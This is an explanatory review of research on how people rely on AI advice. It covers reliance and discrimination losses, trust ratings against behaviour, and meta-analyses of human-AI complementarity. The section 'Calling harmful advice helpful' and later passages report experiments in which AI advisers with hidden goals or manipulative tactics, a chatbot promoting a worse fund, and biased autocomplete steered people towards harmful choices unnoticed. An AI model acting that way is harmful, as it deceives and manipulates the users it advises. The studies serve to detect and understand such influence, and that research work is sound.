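Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. People over-rely if they follow the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the rational decision-maker would, and under-rely if they follow it in a smaller share. The size of the loss depends on how much the error worsens the outcome. If the person and the AI were equally accurate in every kind of case, for example, people could follow the AI in any share of disagreements without losing anything.

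Knowing the possible gain also makes it easier to compare groups. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, experts gain less than novices from the same AI even if both use it perfectly, because the experts already know more. A smaller improvement among experts therefore does not by itself show that they use the advice badly.

### Adding confidence to the 1,000 decisions

Suppose the participants in the 1,000-decision example also rate their confidence in each first answer as high or low. They and the AI disagree in 340 cases:

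| Confidence in first answer | Disagreements | Person right | AI right | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 130 | 90 | 40 | Keep own answer |
| Low | 210 | 30 | 180 | Switch to the AI's |

The rational decision-maker keeps the person's answer when confidence is high and switches to the AI's when it is low. That gives 90 + 180 right answers, plus the 580 cases where the person and the AI were both right at first, so the benchmark is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. The baseline is the AI's 80%.

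Participants switched in only 162 disagreements. A rational decision-maker limited to 162 switches would make all of them where confidence was low. About 139 of those switches would be right, and so would about 7 of the 48 low-confidence answers left unchanged. Adding the 90 and 580 correct answers from the other cases gives a total of about 815.7, or 81.6%. Participants scored 80.2%.

| | Calculation | Share of the possible gain |
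| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance loss | (85 − 81.6) / 5 | 69% |
| Discrimination loss | (81.6 − 80.2) / 5 | 27% |
| Achieved | (80.2 − 80) / 5 | 4% |

Participants therefore under-relied on the advice, since they switched in 48% of disagreements, whereas the rational decision-maker would have switched in 62%. The rational decision-maker would have switched to wrong advice in 30 cases, as participants did, so both have an RSR of 0.75. They differ in RAIR, which was 0.60 for participants and would have been 0.82 for the rational decision-maker.

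The totals would fit people who switched in about 150 of the low-confidence disagreements and 12 of the high-confidence ones. Such people already use their confidence fairly well. Their main mistake is keeping about 60 answers they doubted, so warning them to be more sceptical of the AI would probably make them less accurate.

The possible gain also depends on the confidence ratings. Without them, the rational decision-maker would know only that the AI is right in 220 of the 340 disagreements, and would follow it every time and score 80%. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes a general test of this kind, which measures how much a rational decision-maker who has the AI's predictions would gain from also seeing people's decisions. In the example, people's yes-or-no answers add nothing, while their answers and confidence together add 5 points. *Explaining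 and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends the idea to any signal. If a signal would add a lot to the decisions people already make, they have not made full use of it.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to data from three earlier experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with different amounts of help from an AI. Lai and Tan concluded that people became more accurate and trusted the AI more as it provided more information, and that telling people the AI's accuracy worked best. In the reanalysis, always following the AI beat the participants in every condition. Even the rational decision-maker did only slightly better than the AI alone, which is unsurprising because the AI was far more accurate than unaided people, who were close to guessing. The experiment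 therefore had almost no chance of finding complementarity.

Guo and colleagues also found a smaller discrimination loss among people who learned the AI's accuracy than among those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was better. That explanation is doubtful, because the figure was the same for every review. The losses are also hard to interpret here because they are divided by a possible gain close to zero, which turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in loss.

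The second reanalysis covers the LSAT questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Guo and colleagues confirm that people achieved complementarity and that explanations added nothing, but find that people gained only a small part of what was possible. Most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. People also followed it more often than the rational decision-maker would have, as Bansal and colleagues suspected, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall. If this is right, explanations that make people generally more cautious won't help much, and people need to know which questions the AI is likely to get wrong.

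In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others saw it after giving their own answer. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first came closer to the benchmark, with a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore help people follow the AI about as often as they should without helping them choose when to follow it. This evidence is weaker than that from the other two reanalyses because the two groups scored similarly and the result depends partly on small differences between their baselines.

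Guo and colleagues also conclude that people were better at giving a probability of re-arrest than a yes-or-no answer, but their scoring rule favours probabilities. They scored both kinds of answer as 1 − (*answer* − *outcome*)², where the outcome is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 otherwise. Someone who answered "50%" for every defendant would score 0.75, while someone who guessed yes or no at random would average 0.50. Better evidence for their conclusion is that people with AI advice scored higher than unaided people on the probability task but not on the yes-or-no task.

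### When the benchmark knows too much

The benchmark can be too high if it uses detailed signals. The 1,000-decision example has only two levels of confidence, with more than 100 disagreements at each, so it is easy to estimate who is usually right. If the signal is the full text of a review, every case may be unique, and a rational decision-maker who learns from the experiment's own data can then look up who was right in each one.

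Guo and colleagues call this overfitting. It would raise the benchmark in the example from 85% to 92%, since the decision-maker would get every case right except the 80 where both sides were wrong. It would also change the diagnosis:

| | Benchmark using confidence | Overfitted benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible score | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| Best score at people's reliance level | 81.6% | 86.2% |
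| Reliance loss | 69% | 48% |
| Discrimination loss | 27% | 50% |
| Achieved | 4% | 2% |

The participants' behaviour is the same in both columns, but the main problem changes from under-reliance to poor discrimination.

Guo and colleagues therefore treat the overfitted score as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases together and find the best choice for each group. They use held-out data to check that the groups are not so small that the decision-maker is memorising answers. The true benchmark should lie between the two bounds.

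Their main results use the upper bound, which matters most for the LSAT experiment. That experiment had only 20 questions, so a decision-maker who has seen the data knows which ones the AI got wrong. No participant could have known this, so some of the discrimination loss must come from the method. Discrimination loss was still larger than reliance loss when the researchers used the lower bound, so the conclusion seems sound, but the size of the discrimination loss is uncertain.

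### Why the person's own answer matters

All these measures require the person's own answer, which is missing when an experiment shows the advice from the start. For the hotel reviews and the LSAT questions, Guo and colleagues represent it with a random draw from people's answers to the same item. This method leaves out whatever a particular participant knew that others didn't.

The benchmark also assumes that the final decision will be either the person's original answer or the AI's. On a multiple-choice question, someone might see the AI's answer, realise that both are wrong and choose a third. With numerical estimates, the best answer is often somewhere between the two. People can also correct mistakes that the AI made too, as clinicians did in the colitis study that Campagner and colleagues analysed. A rational decision-maker limited to the two original answers could do none of this,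 so real people can in principle beat the benchmark.

### Whose payoff counts

Experimenters usually score accuracy, but participants also care about time and effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out what this does to the best decision. If a right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β and solving the problem yourself takes effort worth λ, you should accept the AI's answer whenever

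P(AI right) ≥ P(you right) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and avoiding the effort is worth 1 penny to the participant. The last term is about 17 percentage points, so a participant who would be right 80% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right 65% of the time. The experimenter would record over-reliance, although the participant had made the best choice for themselves. If the reward were 60 pence, the term would shrink to less than 2 points.

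Holstein and colleagues tested three payment schemes on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had classified the photograph themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified the photograph themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

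| | Flat reward | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Final accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced recorded reliance on the AI, but actual reliance fell by less. Several participants wrote that they chose to classify photographs themselves just to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, far too small to detect reliably with 60 people in each group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that payment changes how people appear to rely on AI, but only weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

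People outside the laboratory may have different payoffs. A hospital, for example, may consider a missed tumour much worse than a false alarm. If participants report honest probabilities, a researcher can calculate the best action for any set of payoffs without running a new experiment. Someone who puts the chance of a delay at 40% should refuse the flight under Hullman and colleagues' payoffs, but should book it if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The person might still choose differently. In the re-arrest experiment, people's probabilities did not consistently match their own yes-or-no answers.

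## Trust and confidence ratings compared with behaviour

Most experiments measure both how participants use the AI's advice and how they rate the AI. Raees and Papangelis found both measures in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ratings are inexpensive, and an organisation can collect them without knowing the right answers. But in several experiments from 2026, ratings were a poor guide to how people used the advice.

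### What researchers ask

The best-known trust questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). Participants rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is reliable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". To get a single score, researchers usually subtract each unfavourable rating from 8 and then average all 12 values. If someone rates every favourable statement 5 and every unfavourable one 2, their score is (7 × 5 + 5 × 6) / 12, or about 5.4.

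Later questionnaires measure separate reasons for trust. One by Moritz Körber has 19 items, including some on the system's competence, its predictability and its developers' intentions. Many experimenters ask just one question, such as "How much do you trust this AI?" This is quick enough to repeat after every case, but the answers are noisier.

Studies also commonly ask participants to rate their confidence in their own answer before and after seeing the advice, or to say whether they would rather have advice from a person or an AI. Neither is a measure of trust itself. Some researchers call following advice "demonstrated trust", so a paper that reports higher trust may be describing behaviour rather than attitudes.

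### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. A person over-trusts the system when they expect more of it than it can deliver. Lee and See also describe *resolution*, which is how well a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

To measure calibration, a researcher needs trust and accuracy on the same scale. A researcher can't tell whether a trust rating of 5.4 out of 7 is too high for an AI that is right 80% of the time. But if participants estimate the AI's accuracy, the researcher can subtract its actual accuracy from their estimate. Participants who believed Cabrera and colleagues' claim of 90% accuracy, for example, over-trusted the AI by 17 percentage points, because it was right only 73% of the time.

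Participants can also estimate the chance that each recommendation is right. The researcher then groups recommendations by their rating and calculates

calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × |rating_k − accuracy_k|

where n_k is the number of recommendations in group k and N is the total. Suppose two participants, Ana and Ben, rate the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right:

| | Rating | Recommendations | Right |
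| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 80% | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Ben | 100% | 50 | 48 (96%) |
| Ben | 80% | 50 | 32 (64%) |

Ana's calibration error is zero. Ben over-trusts the AI, and his calibration error is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16, or 10 points. Yet Ben's ratings are more useful because they partly separate right advice from wrong. If he could get 35 of the 50 lower-rated cases right by himself, he could follow the AI on the rest and score 83%. Ana can't use her ratings to decide when to follow the AI, and she would score 80% by following it every time. If a study reported only average over-trust, Ana would rank above Ben.

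### Calling harmful advice helpful

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether people notice when an AI adviser works against them. Each of 233 participants considered three hypothetical decisions, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as handling a fight with a friend). For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again.

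One version of the AI tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

| | Helpful AI | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted to a harmful option, financial | 28%\* | 61% | 60% |
| Shifted to a harmful option, emotional | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Called the AI helpful, financial | 98% | 87% | 79% |
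| Called the AI helpful, emotional | 87% | 86% | 76% |
| Mentioned signs of ulterior motives, financial | 0% | 13% | 29% |
| Mentioned signs of ulterior motives, emotional | 3% | 8% | 10% |

\* The paper's abstract gives 36%.

A company that surveyed only users of the second AI would find that nearly nine in ten considered it helpful. The ratings had some value, since fewer people called the third AI helpful than the first, but this was visible only by comparison with an honest adviser. Each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

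The study appeared in PNAS in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that in this version, the hidden goal raised preference for an inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. The emotional effect may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. Participants' choices had no real financial or social consequences, and people might check advice more carefully when their choices do.

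### Preferring people but using the AI

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes studied stated preferences for human or AI advisers in three investment experiments. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) describes the first two, which had 138 and 578 participants. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). They then played 32 or 26 rounds of an investment game for real money. In each round, they chose an amount to invest, saw advice from a human or an AI, and chose again.

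Participants in the first experiment slightly preferred humans, with an average preference of 57. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no detectable difference between human and AI advice. The second experiment replicated these results. In *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a news report on the finished study, Antipov (2026) says that more than 1,250 people took part and that most preferred human advice. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human, but they were no less responsive to the AI's advice.

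This is weaker evidence against preference ratings than it seems, because an average of 57 is close to indifference and gave little reason to expect a large difference in behaviour. Participants with strong preferences did give more weight to the adviser they preferred. Musso also found that people's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference did.

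*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) suggests that people's preferences matter more when they can choose their adviser. It reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, but in the experiment that let people choose, most picked the professional.

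People may be judging AI in general when they state a preference, and a particular piece of advice when they act. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes an experiment in which nearly 650 people considered an ethical dilemma. Of those who saw no answers to it, 72% said they would not prefer an AI's answer. The figure was 53% among people who read a human answer and an AI answer and were told which was which, and 46% among people who read both without being told. Reading the answers therefore reduced reluctance by 19 points when the sources were identified. The further 7-point drop when they were not identified could be due to chance with groups of this size.

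Studies differ on whether human or AI advice has more influence. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong advantage for human advice in decisions. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found that a chatbot steered people's choice between two funds more effectively than paid human advisers did. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, it lowered the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not reduce its influence.

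### Higher trust without different decisions, and the reverse

In an experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

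The result shows that higher trust ratings can occur without different decisions on average. The advice may still have affected individuals, since the average could stay the same if some advisers persuaded people to give more and others to give less. A two-step design would reveal this by recording each person's intended donation before the conversation. Participants also rated the chatbots as more sycophantic, and an adviser that endorses whatever someone already plans to do may earn good ratings without changing the decision.

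Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found the opposite pattern. They asked 240 people to rank three drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. For half the participants, the AI adapted its arguments to their values and circumstances, without changing its recommendation or evidence. Adapting the arguments led more people to change their ranking (59%, compared with 35% in the other group) and moved rankings towards the AI's.

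The treatment caused a large change in behaviour but had no detectable effect on seven ratings of the AI, including its correctness, its likeability and two kinds of trust. A researcher who relied on the ratings alone would have missed the change in behaviour. With 120 people in each group, the experiment could have missed small changes in the ratings. The researchers chose stocks for which several rankings were defensible, so the experiment shows that people were influenced but cannot show that they over-relied on the AI.

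### Confidence after a disagreement

Advice can also affect people who keep their original answer. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. After a short conversation, 440 participants predicted how much money another player had given them and rated their confidence. The researchers then showed each participant an estimate that supposedly came from an AI but that they had set above or below the participant's own. Participants then made a final prediction.

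Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among people who rejected the advice than among the others. On its own, a weight of advice of 0 would suggest that the advice had no effect on the people who rejected it. The study had no group without advice, so it provides only limited evidence that the advice caused the fall. Some people might have become less confident just from being asked twice. Those who rejected the advice may also have differed from the others from the start.

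Losing confidence is often the right response to disagreement. Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

A person whose answer differs from the AI's should keep it but be less sure of it. If the two answers match, the chance that the person is right rises to 78%. With an AI that is right on 80% of questions instead, a disagreement leaves the person with only a 37% chance of being right, so they should switch. Whether a fall in confidence is reasonable therefore depends on the AI's accuracy. In Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment, the advice contained no information.

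Confidence can also rise without good reason. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to an AI made people less willing to say "I don't know", and their confidence nearly doubled while their accuracy fell to about a third.

### Why ratings and behaviour differ

Whether someone should follow the AI depends on how likely they are to be right without it, as well as on how much they trust it. Someone who thinks the AI is right 60% of the time should follow it on questions where they would be right only 50% of the time, and ignore it where they would be right 90%. Two people with equal trust can therefore reasonably behave differently, and a person can sensibly rely on an adviser they don't much like if no better one is available.

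Beliefs about AI may also matter more before people accept its advice than after. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* found that beliefs about the AI's performance affect trust in its advice, but that people who accept the advice treat it much like advice from another person.

Participants may also be rating something other than accuracy. Cheung found that the chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often than the human advisers did, which could make the chatbots seem trustworthy whether or not their advice was good. Without feedback, participants have little else to base their ratings on.

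Finally, measurement error can hide a real relationship. Researchers describe the *reliability* of a measure as the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error. The correlation they can expect to observe is

true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behavioural measure)

Suppose trust and reliance have a true correlation of 0.5. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, but the measure of reliance is based on a few decisions per person and has a reliability of only 0.2, the observed correlation will be about 0.2. A study needs about 30 people to detect a correlation of 0.5 four times out of five, but about 190 to detect one of 0.2. A small study that finds no relationship is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

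### What ratings are good for

Ratings are most useful for predicting whether people will use an AI when they have a choice. A laboratory experiment that shows advice to every participant cannot measure this. The investors who picked the human professional would have missed advice that people in the same study tended to follow. Asking people what they intend to do seems to work better than asking which adviser they prefer, at least in Musso's experiments.

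General attitudes towards AI may also help to identify people who are likely to use advice badly, but they are not a dependable warning. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from AI-generated ones, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among people who thought the guidance came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Pearson and colleagues found no similar pattern for guidance labelled as human. Sabour and colleagues found only weak evidence that people who trusted AI more made worse financial choices, and Musso and Kappes found no link between trust and the use of advice.

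Researchers also need ratings to find out whether people notice an AI's influence. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty. Biased writing suggestions moved participants' opinions towards the AI's position without their noticing, and warning them did not prevent the shift. Researchers could measure the shift by comparing opinions, but they needed participants' own reports to learn that it had gone unnoticed. They have to ask about influence rather than trust, because the two ratings can differ. Rahman and colleagues' participants correctly reported that the personalised arguments had influenced them more, although their trust ratings had not changed.

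Confidence ratings can improve decisions if people are more confident when they are right. One measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the ratings do not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The value is 0.78 for the 340 disagreements in the 1,000-decision example, which is why those ratings raised the best possible score from 80% to 85%.

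Soleimanof and Neufeld found that some people use their confidence to decide whether to follow advice. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. To use confidence as evidence about a person's own judgement, experimenters have to collect it before showing the advice, because a later rating also reflects whether the AI agreed.

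## What the pooled experiments show

On average, people who work with generative AI do better than people who work alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found this in October 2026 with a *meta-analysis*, which combined the results of experiments from 420 papers.

Every comparison is expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores, with a correction for small samples. Suppose 20 people without AI average 70% and 20 people with AI average 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups. Dividing the 5-point difference by 10 gives 0.5. Multiplying that by 1 − 3/(4 × 38 − 1), where 38 is the number of people minus 2, gives a g of 0.49.

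| | g | 95% confidence interval | Comparisons | Experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI against people alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 1,955 | 451 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 | 171 | 54 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The second row has far fewer comparisons because most of the experiments didn't measure how well the AI performed alone.

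### How AI agents selected the studies

Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents for most of the work. In June 2026 they collected 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. An agent then followed citations to and from every paper that qualified, which brought the total to 15,495 records. A second agent, using GPT-6.1 Sol, read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. A third, using GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and recorded their averages, standard deviations, group sizes and design features. The process repeats on a schedule, so the totals on the project's website will change.

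To qualify, a paper had to be in English, peer-reviewed and about a real generative AI system. The last requirement excludes simple predictive models and invented advice, such as Cabrera and colleagues' mock predictions. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used AI well behind today's.

The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of screening, full-text review and data extraction. An agent running on Claude Fable 5.1 checked another 30 at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

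These results are encouraging, but samples of 30 cannot rule out a fair number of mistakes. If 10% of papers contained a wrong number, a sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance of including none of them. Missed studies are even harder to detect. If 2% of the 13,092 records rejected at screening were eligible, the analysis would be missing about 260 papers, and a sample of 30 rejected records would have about a 55% chance of including none of them.

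### The same pattern in 2024

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. It pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on non-generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). All 106 experiments measured how the AI performed alone, so both averages describe the same experiments, unlike the 2026 averages.

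The two analyses agree, which is good evidence that the pattern holds for more than one kind of AI. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that combinations have become worse, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the 2026 figure would be −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

The 2024 analysis gave some reason to expect an improvement. The shortfall was 0.56 for studies published in 2020 and 0.47 for 2021, but the averages for 2022 and 2023 were slightly positive (0.01 and 0.11). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022 and 2023 studies show no overall effect in either direction. The 2026 result does not continue the upward trend, possibly because better AI also raises the score that people with AI have to beat.

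### Which features of a study matter

A *moderator* is a feature that is associated with larger or smaller effects. The table shows the main moderators that Vaccaro and colleagues examined in 2024.

| | Comparisons | Against people alone | Against the better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
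| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

The results differ most by whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the two comparisons are the same, and the figures differ slightly only because of how the model weights the studies. A separate analysis of those 121 comparisons gives 0.39 for both. When the AI was better, people gained more from its help but still did much worse than the AI alone. The 2026 analysis also found that people gained more when the AI was better.

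In the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI worked better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, than on decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can supply the ideas while the AI does the routine parts. However, the average effect of 0.19 for creation tasks could be due to chance, and it may partly reflect weak AI. People with AI beat the AI alone by 1.07 on creation tasks and by 0.22 on decision tasks, which suggests that the AI of 2020 to 2023 was relatively poor at creating things. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI performed similarly on creation tasks, while the AI was clearly better at decisions.

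The 2024 analysis found no detectable effect of explanations. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI provided explanations (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a similar link with complementarity. The older explanations were often highlighted words or lists of influential features, while chatbots can produce explanations in full sentences, so the two analyses may not be measuring the same thing.

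Evidence on dividing the work has also changed. The 2024 analysis had only four comparisons, from three experiments, in which the researchers had assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI:

| Division of the work | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physiotherapists gave feedback on the AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI made the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
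| The AI classified images where it expected to beat a person and passed on the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| The AI drafted summaries and people edited them (score out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The average was positive (0.22), but with so few comparisons it could easily have arisen by chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and better results relative to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (p = 0.031). The second result is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests, and about one test in 20 gives a p-value below 0.05 when there is no real effect. It is more believable because Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on X-rays and fact-checking also found that most of the benefit came from deciding who should handle each case.

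### How study design shapes the averages

The reported average effect of −0.23 depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose to study. The AI alone did better than people alone in 249 of the 370 comparisons from 2024, or 67%. The average effect was −0.54 in those comparisons and 0.46 in the ones where people did better. Weighting the two averages by their shares of the comparisons gives −0.21, close to the reported figure. If researchers had chosen equal numbers of both kinds of task, the same calculation would give −0.04.

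The 2026 shortfall may also be unrepresentative, because it comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, those that measured how the AI performed alone.

Hedges' g also puts speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, although a gain of 0.5 in each may have very different practical value. Even when studies all measure accuracy, g depends on the length of the test. Suppose people's true accuracy has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and an AI raises everyone's accuracy by 5 points. If each person answers 10 questions, luck increases the standard deviation of scores to about 15 points, and g is about 0.33. With 100 questions, the standard deviation is about 7 points and g is about 0.74, although the AI helps just as much.

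The experiments differ so much that the average effect doesn't reliably predict the result of any one of them. *I²*, the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain, was above 90% for both comparisons in both analyses. *I²* doesn't show how far apart the results are, but the 2024 analysis also estimated that the true effects, measured against the better of the person or the AI alone, have a standard deviation of about 1.1. If those effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, 95% of them lie between −2.4 and 1.9, and about 42% are above zero. The share was similar in the raw results, where 44% of 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks showed complementarity. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that combining people and AI usually fails badly, or that a particular combination will fail.

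The gain over people alone is more consistent, since the same calculation puts about 84% of true effects above zero. But it may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains in both analyses. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Neither analysis found clear evidence of this problem in the comparison with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

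### Why the better of two is hard to beat

To be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, people have to settle disagreements in favour of whichever is right, and Campagner and colleagues showed how often clinicians fail to do so. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that human error is not the only difficulty. It assumes that the person and the AI both give calibrated probabilities, so that statements they rate at 80% are true 80% of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate partner, unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner.

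An invented set of 100 statements shows how this can happen:

| Statements | Person's probability | AI's probability | Actually true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

Both partners are calibrated, and each would be right on 70 statements alone. Averaging their probabilities, or following whoever is more confident, gives "true" in all 20 disagreements and scores only 60%. Someone who had learned from earlier cases that the statement is false when the partners disagree would score 80%. Complementarity is possible here, but only for someone who knows what the two partners' judgements indicate in combination, and participants who see only a prediction and a confidence score seldom know that. Under the theorem, the one safe exception is to overrule the usual decision-maker when the other partner is completely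 certain.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because researchers pick the better of the person and the AI after seeing their scores. If the two are equally good, and each measured score is typically off by 3 points in either direction, the higher score will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

Group averages can have the opposite effect and overstate complementarity. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a classroom experiment in which 69 people played a game about ordering stock. People who saw recommendations from an automated system, which combined a standard formula with a language model, earned more than the system did alone. The paper explains that such a result need not mean that any individual did better than both they and the AI would have done alone. Suppose half the participants would score 60% alone, the other half 90%, and the AI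 80%. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the group averages 85%. That beats both the AI's 80% and the unaided average of 75%, but no participant has beaten the better of their own unaided score and the AI's.

The right comparison depends on whether the AI could make the decisions alone. If law or safety rules forbid that, or if the AI is not aligned with the values at stake, the test should be augmentation, meaning whether people do better with the AI than without it. Otherwise the combination should have to beat the AI alone, on a measure that weights mistakes by how serious they are. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, five of them disastrous, while people with AI make 70 errors, one of them disastrous. The AI is 2 percentage points more accurate. But if a disaster is as bad as 100 ordinary errors, the AI's mistakes are equivalent to 545 ordinary errors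 and the combination's to only 169.

### Designing experiments that fit together

A meta-analysis can't easily separate the effects of moderators that tend to occur together. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that no later analysis can fully fix this, because researchers didn't design the original experiments to be comparable. Almaatouq also co-wrote both meta-analyses. The title comes from the psychologist Allen Newell, who complained in 1973 that his colleagues tested one narrow question at a time and never combined the answers.

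Their alternative, *integrative experiment design*, begins with a list of every feature that might matter. Each combination of features is one possible experiment, and together these form a *design space*. Researchers run a sample of the experiments, fit a model to the results and test whether it predicts the outcomes of experiments they have not yet run. They sample because the space grows quickly as features are added. Eight yes-or-no features give 256 possible experiments, and 20 give more than a million. The model can also help researchers choose which experiments to run next.

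Experiments on AI advice might vary whether the AI is more accurate than people, whether it makes the same mistakes as they do, whether people answer first, whether the AI explains its answers, whether it shows its confidence and whether people earn a bonus for accuracy. These six yes-or-no features give 64 designs. Running them all with the same kind of participants could show, for instance, whether explanations help only when the AI is more accurate than people.

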